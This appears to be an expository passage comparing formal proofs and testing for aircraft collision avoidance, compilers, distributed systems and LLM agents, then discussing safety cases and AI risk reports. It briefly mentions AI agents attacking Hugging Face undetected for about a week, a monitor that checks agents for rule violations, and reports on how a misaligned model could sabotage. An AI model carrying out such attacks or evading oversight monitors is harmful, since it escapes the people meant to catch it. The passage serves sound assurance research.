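In one counterexample, two aircraft are 4,000 ft apart and closing at 200 ft/s, so they meet in 20 s. The first is climbing at 33 ft/s. The second is 600 ft higher and descending at 25 ft/s. If neither pilot does anything, the first aircraft will be 560 ft above the second when they meet. But ACAS X advises the first aircraft's pilot not to climb. If the pilot levels off promptly, the aircraft climbs only about 70 ft more, and the two pass about 30 ft apart vertically. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour through simulation and began correcting it.

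Most of the 15 billion counterexamples were less alarming. The researchers replayed a selection in the full system, which resolved many by issuing a second advisory in time. The first theorem had required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, which was stricter than necessary. Jeannin and colleagues proved a new theorem that accepts an advisory if a later one can still correct it. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly pilots respond and how hard they manoeuvre. The researchers turned these cases into test encounters for the ACAS X designers.

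This proof could not have revealed the conflict among three aircraft, because its model contains only two. It also could not have revealed the near collisions that Lee and colleagues found when aircraft turned sharply. The comparison covers only the stored points, while the real system interpolates between them. Jeannin and colleagues describe the comparison as a thorough test, not a verification.

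*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that developers use scripted test flights to validate their simulation tools and find necessary design changes. ACAS Xa, the version that replaces TCAS, then spent nine months in an operational evaluation across the United States.

### Neural networks for drones

ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and it advises horizontal turns. Its developers found that 45 small neural networks totaling less than 3 MB could replace a 2 GB table. Earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network might still misbehave between the tested points.

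In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks, some on dozens of networks, for a total of 171 checks. They proved the property in 130 checks, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in five.

Of the 36 failures, 35 concerned one property, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Giving it the worst score turned out to be acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so the property was wrong. The remaining failure was real, because one network disagreed with the table it was replacing. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

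None of the ten properties covers whether following the advice prevents a collision. A network could satisfy all of them and still give a series of reasonable advisories that ends in a collision. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with safe regions to close this gap. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

### Compilers

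Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 faults to 11 development teams. In one case, a widely distributed version of GCC miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, and the function returned true.

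Yang and colleagues tested several compilers, including CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. The tests exposed six faults that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof didn't cover. Two more faults produced instructions with a number too large for its 16-bit field. The formal model of the processor omitted this limit on the assumption that the next tool in the chain would catch such numbers, which it did.

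CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. In about six years of processor time, Csmith found no case where the newest version generated wrong code. It found 124 faults in the middle stages of GCC and LLVM, which optimise programs, and none in CompCert's.

A test generator's failure to find faults is, by itself, weak evidence that a compiler is correct. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that Csmith also stopped finding faults in GCC and LLVM, and that other techniques then found many more. Csmith's biases had kept it from finding them. When Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, Csmith couldn't generate programs with floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers. The contrast with the other compilers is stronger evidence, since the same generator had found optimisation faults in all of them.

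Testing still finds many faults in ordinary compilers. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) reports 128 previously unknown faults from a six-month campaign, some in GCC and Clang and others in Z3 and cvc5, solvers that verification tools rely on. Proof tools can also find faults in test tools. Donaldson describes how the code-analysis tool Frama-C revealed that some programs generated by Csmith had no defined meaning in C, which Csmith should have prevented.

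*Keel* (2026) repeats the comparison inside the Linux kernel, with two programs that check proofs about other code. Its developers proved one correct and gave both about 64 million random inputs. The proved checker never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The tests exposed five faults in the other, and a 180-byte input could make it read through an invalid pointer. The developers write that random testing "cannot add to a proof, but it tests what the proof trusts", which here means the real compiler and memory.

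### Distributed systems

In a distributed system, several computers cooperate so that a service can survive the failure of one. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 faults in three such systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar.

| Location | Faults | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
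| Specification | 2 | No rule requires the server to carry out each request only once | A server that repeats requests passes |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool overlooks the message that the prover has crashed | Any program passes, even one that asserts a falsehood |
| Interfaces to the network, disk and other resources | 11 | The server deletes its old backup before it has written the new one | A crash in between loses data |

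They searched for more than eight months and found no fault in the protocols, which are the rules the computers use to agree with one another and are notoriously hard to get right.

One of the 11 interface faults is a borderline case. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory and crashed another server. The proof covered which list the function returns, but not how much memory it needs to build that list. The finding of no faults in the verified part therefore applies only to the properties the developers proved.

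Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the specification fault by changing seven lines of IronFleet to disable the code that discards duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness didn't require discarding duplicate requests and that they had known about the gap. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

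Engineers can test a specification with little effort by breaking the program on purpose. On the yard truck, for example, an engineer could delete the code that reports a fault to the supervisor. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not require the truck to report faults.

Fonseca and colleagues also read a year of fault reports for four unverified systems and found 12 protocol faults among 555. Proving the protocols correct would therefore have removed only about 2% of the reported faults, though possibly some of the worst. Another 390 concerned management tools and storage, much of which the verified prototypes didn't have.

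In a mailing-list message, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects that the right comparison is with systems checked by other techniques, to see which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources. Fonseca and colleagues' study can't answer that, and they decline to compare the total counts because the unverified systems are larger and have many more features. The study is still decent evidence that the proofs worked on the protocols.

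### From hazard analysis to formal rules for agents

Some researchers use a walkthrough to decide what to prove about an AI agent. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried this on a calendar assistant that resolves scheduling conflicts. It has three tools, for listing events, changing an event and sending email.

In their example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease during a work meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent moves the meeting, as the user wants, and every tool works correctly, but the agent's email to colleagues mentions the appointment.

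Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA, the walkthrough that looks for unsafe control actions, to anticipate such cases. They listed the people affected and what each one values, turned each value into a possible loss, and asked which behaviour of the agent could cause it. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss. Other attendees want prompt notice, so a delay is a loss. This gave two requirements, which they made precise enough to check:

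| Requirement | Formal rule |
|---|---|
| Emails contain only essential event details, and no private information without the user's permission | Event details are private to people who aren't attending, anything derived from them is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private to its recipient |
| Attendees hear promptly about changes | An email to every attendee directly follows each change to an event |

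The first rule restricts where information may flow, and the second restricts the order of actions. A program outside the agent would enforce them by inspecting every tool call. It would block some calls, require others, allow safe ones without asking, and refer doubtful ones to the user. It needs labels that state what each tool can do, whether data is confidential and whether a source is trustworthy.

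The researchers built a model of this arrangement in Alloy, a tool that explores every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were left out, but found none when they were included. With the rules in place, the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants.

The proof covers a small model, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that intercepts the calls. The result also depends on correct labels. If a tool labels the medical appointment "public", the email can be sent without breaking the rule. The analysis would also miss a leak that takes more steps than Alloy explored.

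The list of hazards also limits the result. The researchers mention that the agent might move an important meeting by mistake, but neither rule covers this. The agent could move a job interview to three in the morning and still satisfy both rules, as long as it notified everyone at once. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) makes the more general point that rules derived from STPA require someone to list the hazards at design time. It proposes checking each action against the live state of the system instead, although someone still has to write the policy for that check.

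*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an AI tool that performs hazard analysis. One hazard is that the tool emails a report while errors remain unresolved. The analysis produced 29 principles, each enforced at a specific place in the code.

The best evidence on real agents comes from rules that don't derive from STPA. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's whole sequence of actions against formal rules. The monitor detected 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Enforcement can therefore miss violations even when the rule is exact. The monitor also exposed a defect in an NVIDIA specification, and the maintainer has acknowledged it.

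### A pattern and some exceptions

The failures in the aircraft, compiler and distributed-system studies came from something the proof had assumed or left out, such as a third aircraft, the width of an instruction field or the amount of memory. No test overturned a completed proof. Proof removed whole classes of fault inside its model, and tests and replayed scenarios exposed mistakes in the model or the specification.

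Proof can expose specification mistakes too, as it did with the drone networks. In *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026), the verifiers found missing safety annotations and incorrect documentation but no new memory-safety faults, apparently because earlier testing had caught them. Writing a formal specification forces people to state exactly what a function requires, which can reveal mistakes before anyone runs a test.

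Formal methods can also be better than testing at finding ordinary faults. *Federated Formal Verification* (2026) reports that a model checker found three faults that random testing and run-time checks had missed in software already in use. *FM-Agent* (2026) uses language models to reason through code step by step against a specification, as in a proof but without a proof's guarantee. This found 339 faults in a compiler called CCC, while simply asking the models whether the code met its specification found 57.

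The most important exception is when tests and proof share a specification. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes AI agents that prove open-source libraries safe by reusing the small programs that developers write for random testing. Each proof covers every input smaller than 64 MB, far more than any test campaign could. But the tests and the proof both cover only the library calls that the small program makes, so if it leaves out a dangerous call, both will miss the problem. Tests expose a mistake in a specification only if the tester gets the expected behaviour from another source.

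### Cost and repeated work

None of these studies reports how many hours people spent on both testing and proof for the same system, so the labour each required can't be compared directly. Some figures for the computing resources used are available.

| Work | Computing | After a design change |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the ACAS X table with the safe regions | 8 days on 480 processor cores | Keep the proof if its assumptions still hold, but repeat the comparison |
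| Checking the ACAS Xu networks | About 10 days, excluding timeouts | Repeat the checks for each retrained network |
| Testing CompCert with Csmith | About 6 years on one processor core | Keep the generator, but run it on the new version |

Eight days on 480 cores is about ten and a half years on one core, which is more computing time than the testing of CompCert took. The ACAS X proof is useful mostly because its safe regions don't depend on any particular table, so when the designers change the scores, they can rerun the comparison without a new proof. An advisory to turn would need new mathematics, because the proof assumes that aircraft fly straight.

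AI is reducing the effort needed for both testing and proof. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe STPA as time-consuming and report that language models could do parts of it accurately. For AI-written proofs, *Pre-QED* lists the cost of running the models as a barrier to making verification as routine as random testing.

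Even when a proof is easy to repeat, repeating it can miss the effect of a change. Suppose the calendar assistant's developers add a tool for chat messages. The privacy rule mentions only email, so the agent could reveal the medical appointment in a chat without breaking the rule, and the repeated proof would still succeed. A rule that keeps private data away from every tool labeled "external write" would cover the new tool, as long as someone gave it that label.

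## Combining the evidence in a safety case

A proof can show that the yard truck stops if its brakes deliver 5 m/s², and a test can measure the deceleration they actually deliver. Neither result is much use to the yard's operator without the other. A safety case combines them in one argument, in which evidence supports smaller claims and those claims support a top claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, require a written reason for every step from a set of subclaims to the claim above them. Most steps also need a side-claim, a condition that makes the step valid. If engineers split "the truck is safe" into one subclaim per hazard, the side-claim is that they have found all the hazards. Without this side-claim, a case can have excellent evidence about every listed hazard and still omit a fatal one.

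A safety case cites a proof in the same way as a test report. It gives the result and the reasons to trust the model and the tools, but does not reproduce the mathematics.

### A safety case for the yard truck

Take the top claim "no truck in this yard hits a stationary obstacle". It covers the yard as it really is, wet days included.

| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The planner can't release the brakes or speed the truck up once the monitor has ordered braking | Inspection of the wiring, a model checker's search of the brake controller, tests with a planner that always accelerates |
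| 2. If the monitor orders braking in time and the brakes deliver the assumed deceleration, the truck stops at least 1 m short | The four-step proof |
| 3. The brakes always deliver the assumed deceleration | Measured stops |
| 4. The monitor detects every obstacle in time | Tests with pallets and trailers, the check for a frozen scanner that came out of the FMEA |
| 5. Nothing enters the lane too close to a moving truck | Scenario analysis of the pallet stacks, inspection of the new barriers around them |

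The side-claim is that these five cover every way a truck could hit a stationary obstacle. Its evidence is two independent walkthroughs and the yard's accident records.

A defeater is a reason to doubt any part of the safety case. One defeater for the third subclaim is that the brakes may be weaker on some days than the monitor assumes. The team has already accounted for rain. When a sensor detects it, the monitor assumes a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and brakes at 23 m. Tests on wet, level ground gave 2.6 m/s², which seems to resolve the doubt.

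A walkthrough then shows that part of the yard slopes downhill by 5%. In a test on the wet slope, the truck decelerates at only 2.1 m/s², so it needs 25.8 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 3.4 m/s. The team uses 2 m/s² in the proof, which moves the braking point to 28 m. No single method could have answered this defeater, because the proof assumes a value for the deceleration, the walkthrough doesn't supply one, and the first tests didn't cover the slope.

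Some doubt remains because spilled oil could weaken braking further. The team can clean the lanes and record how much room each stop leaves, but somebody has to decide whether to accept the remaining doubt.

A safety case also has to be updated when the design changes. The five-reading rule, which delayed the monitor's braking, would affect the second and fourth subclaims, but the team can see this only if the case records which evidence depends on which part of the design. In *An Agile Approach to Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems*, Kaiser, Soden and colleagues (2025) generate the safety case for a motorway driving system from the model engineers use to design it, so they can trace a design change to the parts of the argument it affects.

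### A claim about a robot, split down to evidence

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) give a real example in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*. Their simulated robot visits numbered tiles around a circular room in order, using seven laser beams and a navigation policy it learned by trial and error. The safety requirement is zero collisions with infrastructure. They split the claim that the robot meets this requirement into three subclaims and then six more, with eight items of evidence at the lowest level. Their October paper sets out to supply four of these items: performance measurements, a log of failures and collisions, a list of newly discovered edge cases, and a hazard report.

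To get this evidence, one language model writes layouts of tiles and obstacles, a second criticises them, and a simulator runs each layout 50 times. If the robot does badly, the first model writes similar layouts; otherwise it writes different ones. The 512 layouts produced more collisions than either of two sets of 512 random layouts.

In one layout, with obstacles clustered near the start, the robot had 144 collisions in 50 runs. A collision doesn't end a run, so only seven runs failed, two by running out of time and five by ending at a wrong tile. The other 43 counted as successes. A safety case therefore can't use the success rate as evidence of collision avoidance.

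The collisions refute "zero collisions", at least in simulation. The evidence instead supports the claim that the team has searched for weaknesses and recorded them. Hodge and colleagues also describe the goal as making the risk of collision "as low as reasonably practicable". That goal could be met despite a collision, depending on what further improvements would cost, so a finished case would need to use one goal or the other. They treat the failures as reasons to train the robot further or add a safety monitor, which is the right response to a defeater that turns out to be true.

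The evidence has defeaters of its own. There is no measure of how much of the layout space the search covered, and all the obstacles stand still. Some layouts had more than the permitted ten obstacles, so failures in those may lie outside the conditions the robot is meant for. The researchers didn't keep the replay logs, so the causes in the hazard report are still hypotheses.

### Assurance 2.0

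Bloomfield and Rushby's method, introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), sets a very high standard for how convincing such an argument must be. The argument should be *indefeasible*, meaning that its authors have considered every credible doubt thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that could change the decision.

They want each step to be deductive, meaning that the claim must be true if its subclaims and side-claim are. They argue that if the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the claim, either the reasoning is wrong or a subclaim is missing. For example, "the truck passed 3,000 stopping tests, so it will stop in this yard" lacks the subclaim that the stops in those tests were like the ones in the yard.

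A safety case should separate what somebody measured from the conclusion drawn from it. In the Second World War, the US Army Air Force examined damaged aircraft that had returned from combat to decide where to add armour. The fuselage had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot and the engines 1.11. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the engines had fewer holes because aircraft hit there were less likely to return, so he advised armouring the engines rather than the fuselage.

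When a reviewer attaches a defeater to a claim, the claim counts as unsupported until someone resolves the doubt. The authors can show that the defeater is false, change the argument or the system, or accept it as a residual doubt if the risk is small enough. Small doubts can add up, so ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool may be acceptable where a hundred would not be.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim in the case is that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day. The evidence for this claim has a defeater, and the researchers assume, for illustration, that the remaining doubt is minor and concerns only the speed of detection. That assumption was generous, given that OpenAI took about a week to notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. The researchers also note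 that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for how strong evidence must be, so practitioners have to set their own.

### Eliminative argumentation

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, start from the doubts. Confidence in a claim grows as people identify reasons to doubt it and eliminate them, an idea they trace to Francis Bacon. They distinguish three kinds of defeater, which look like this for the claim that the truck's brakes are strong enough:

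- A *rebutting* defeater contradicts the claim: a truck braked in time and still hit a trailer.
- An *undermining* defeater attacks the evidence: the instrument that measured the deceleration was faulty.
- An *undercutting* defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim: the measurements were right, but the team made them all on dry ground.

The approach also works for proofs. *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World* (Goodenough and Weinstock, 2015) gives the example of a physical triangle with sides of 3 and 4 and a right angle between them. Pythagoras's theorem proves that the third side is 5. The claim to be supported is that the real side is within 0.02 of 5, with 99% confidence. But the measured sides may be off by 0.02 and the angle by 1 degree (each with 99% confidence). These errors reduce the confidence that the third side is within 0.02 of 5 to 66%, so the claim fails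 even though the proof is valid. Most of the uncertainty comes from the angle, so the engineers would do best to measure that again.

Their short list of doubts about a proof can serve as a checklist: the model may not match the system, its parameters may be wrong, the theorem may not express the property people care about, or the proof may contain a bug. They also suggest checking that trivial properties of the model can be proved, because a model that fails this check is probably broken.

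Eliminative argumentation has a more modest end point than Assurance 2.0. Goodenough and colleagues say that people can identify only as many defeaters as is practicable, never all of them, just as no hazard analysis finds every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby want confidence that no important doubt has been overlooked. That is a good aim for the people writing a safety case, but a reader can directly check only which doubts they considered, not whether they missed an important one.

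Goodenough and colleagues propose expressing confidence as the number of identified doubts, or defeaters, that reviewers have eliminated. If they have eliminated eight of ten, confidence is "8|10". *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that this does not specify how much confidence each eliminated doubt adds. The count is also easy to inflate. If the team then adds twenty trivial doubts and dismisses them all, confidence rises to "28|30", even though the two serious doubts remain.

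### Putting a number on confidence

Other researchers have tried to calculate confidence in the top claim from confidence in the evidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such proposals. Most of the proposers had offered a worked example with a plausible answer, which doesn't show that a method gives good answers in general. Graydon and Holloway looked for examples with implausible answers and list them for nine of the twelve. (Bloomfield and Rushby write that all twelve failed.)

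In one safety argument, a system is considered safe because engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. With 85% confidence that the list is complete, the method gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. With only 0.01% confidence in the list, meaning it almost certainly omits a hazard, the method still gives 86.4% confidence in safety.

Averaging has a different problem, which is that the result depends on how the claim is divided. Two subclaims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger one into ten subclaims, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

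Multiplying confidences avoids this but gives a lower result for more detailed arguments. Five subclaims at 95% confidence each give 77% overall, and twenty give 36%. Deleting a branch of the argument and its evidence therefore raises the result. Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended multiplication, or a more cautious version that adds up the doubts, but no longer recommend either for general use.

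*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives their replacement. The calculation depends on why a claim has several subclaims. A proof and a set of tests that support the same claim in different ways can together raise confidence in it, whereas subclaims about separate hazards each cover only part of the risk. The calculation then multiplies the result by the confidence in the side-claim. In the hazard-list example, this gives 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and 0.009% when it is 0.01%.

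They also reply that reviewers should judge the argument sound before anyone calculates anything, and that reviewers would reject a case with such a doubtful list. This answers the examples, but it relies mainly on reviewers to catch such flaws, and they may not notice that the list is incomplete. Graydon and Holloway asked for controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone relies on a number to approve a critical system, and showing that a new method handles the old counterexamples is not that kind of evidence.

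One of Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas is useful even with rough numbers. If P is the probability that the argument is correct, the overall risk is

R = P × (risk if it is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose the truck's safety case supports a rate of 1 collision in 100,000 approaches. If the case is wrong and the monitor never helps, the truck hits something every time its planner fails, which happens in 1 approach in 1,000. With 95% confidence in the case, the overall rate is about 1 in 17,000, and most of that comes from the 5% chance that the case is wrong. To meet the operator's limit of 1 in 50,000, the team would need about 99% confidence in the case, and more evidence for the figure of 1 in 100,000 would hardly help.

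### The Nimrod review

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they tend to look for evidence that it is safe. The best-known example is the safety case for Britain's fleet of Nimrod military patrol aircraft, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, finished in 2005. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died.

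The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the accident for the British government, reported in 2009 that the safety case could have prevented it. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about thirty years, and they used the safety case to document that belief. The case left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. It listed the hazard of fuel and a hot air duct in the part of the aircraft where the fire probably began, but wrongly rated the risk as tolerable.

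This result is disappointing because Britain adopted safety cases partly to make people think. According to Graydon and Holloway, a British committee had found in the 1970s that detailed safety rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, and safety cases were meant to make operators assess their own risks.

The usual remedy is to have someone argue the other side. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes asking the engineer who writes the case to argue that the system is unsafe, so that confirmation bias helps to find faults. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) held two workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters in the team's argument templates for autonomous systems. Assessors can also commission their own analyses.

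Formal independence isn't enough, though. Haddon-Cave found that the defence company QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, had approved the work without checking it properly. A customer could test an adviser by planting a few serious errors in a draft and seeing how many the adviser finds. A record of the defeaters also helps, because an assessor who finds only trivial ones in it knows that nobody has challenged the case seriously.

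### What rules and laboratories ask for

Current rules differ in how much of a safety case they require.

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign the code agree to write risk scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, evaluate the model, and estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. They then report why they consider the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions, in effect defeaters, would invalidate that justification. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe that the code treats evaluations as a primary way of analysing a model.

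UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires a complete safety case and an independent assessment of it. It leaves design and methods largely to the developer, but lists common pitfalls and topics the case must address.

AI laboratories also publish risk reports. In its 2026 sabotage reports, Anthropic examines ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely.

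| | Form of argument | Main evidence accepted | Proof required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Justification that the risks are acceptable | Scenarios, model evaluations, risk estimates, monitoring after release | No |
| UL 4600 | Full safety case | Hazard analysis, simulation, physical tests, data from use, proofs where they help | No |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Argument about each route to catastrophe | Behavioural audits, capability tests, monitoring | No |

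Requiring a proof that a whole model behaves safely would make little sense for the EU or Anthropic, since nobody can yet produce one. Proofs about the software around a model are more realistic, and all three could accommodate them.

Anthropic states its conclusion in words, such as "low" for the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models. Words avoid the false precision that worries Graydon and Holloway, but readers can interpret them very differently. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where officials' different interpretations of "fair chance" contributed to the failure. A company could state a range and explain what would move its estimate outside it.

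Ziosi and colleagues warn that evaluations alone can't establish risk, because they mostly measure what a model can do. There is little guidance on turning the results into an estimate of harm, and many of the controls meant to prevent harm lack a long record of use. Companies' safety frameworks also focus less on what a model has access to and how it is deployed, which are the subjects of architectural claims. For example, a capability test can't show whether an agent's building-permit tool will run without a supervisor's confirmation.
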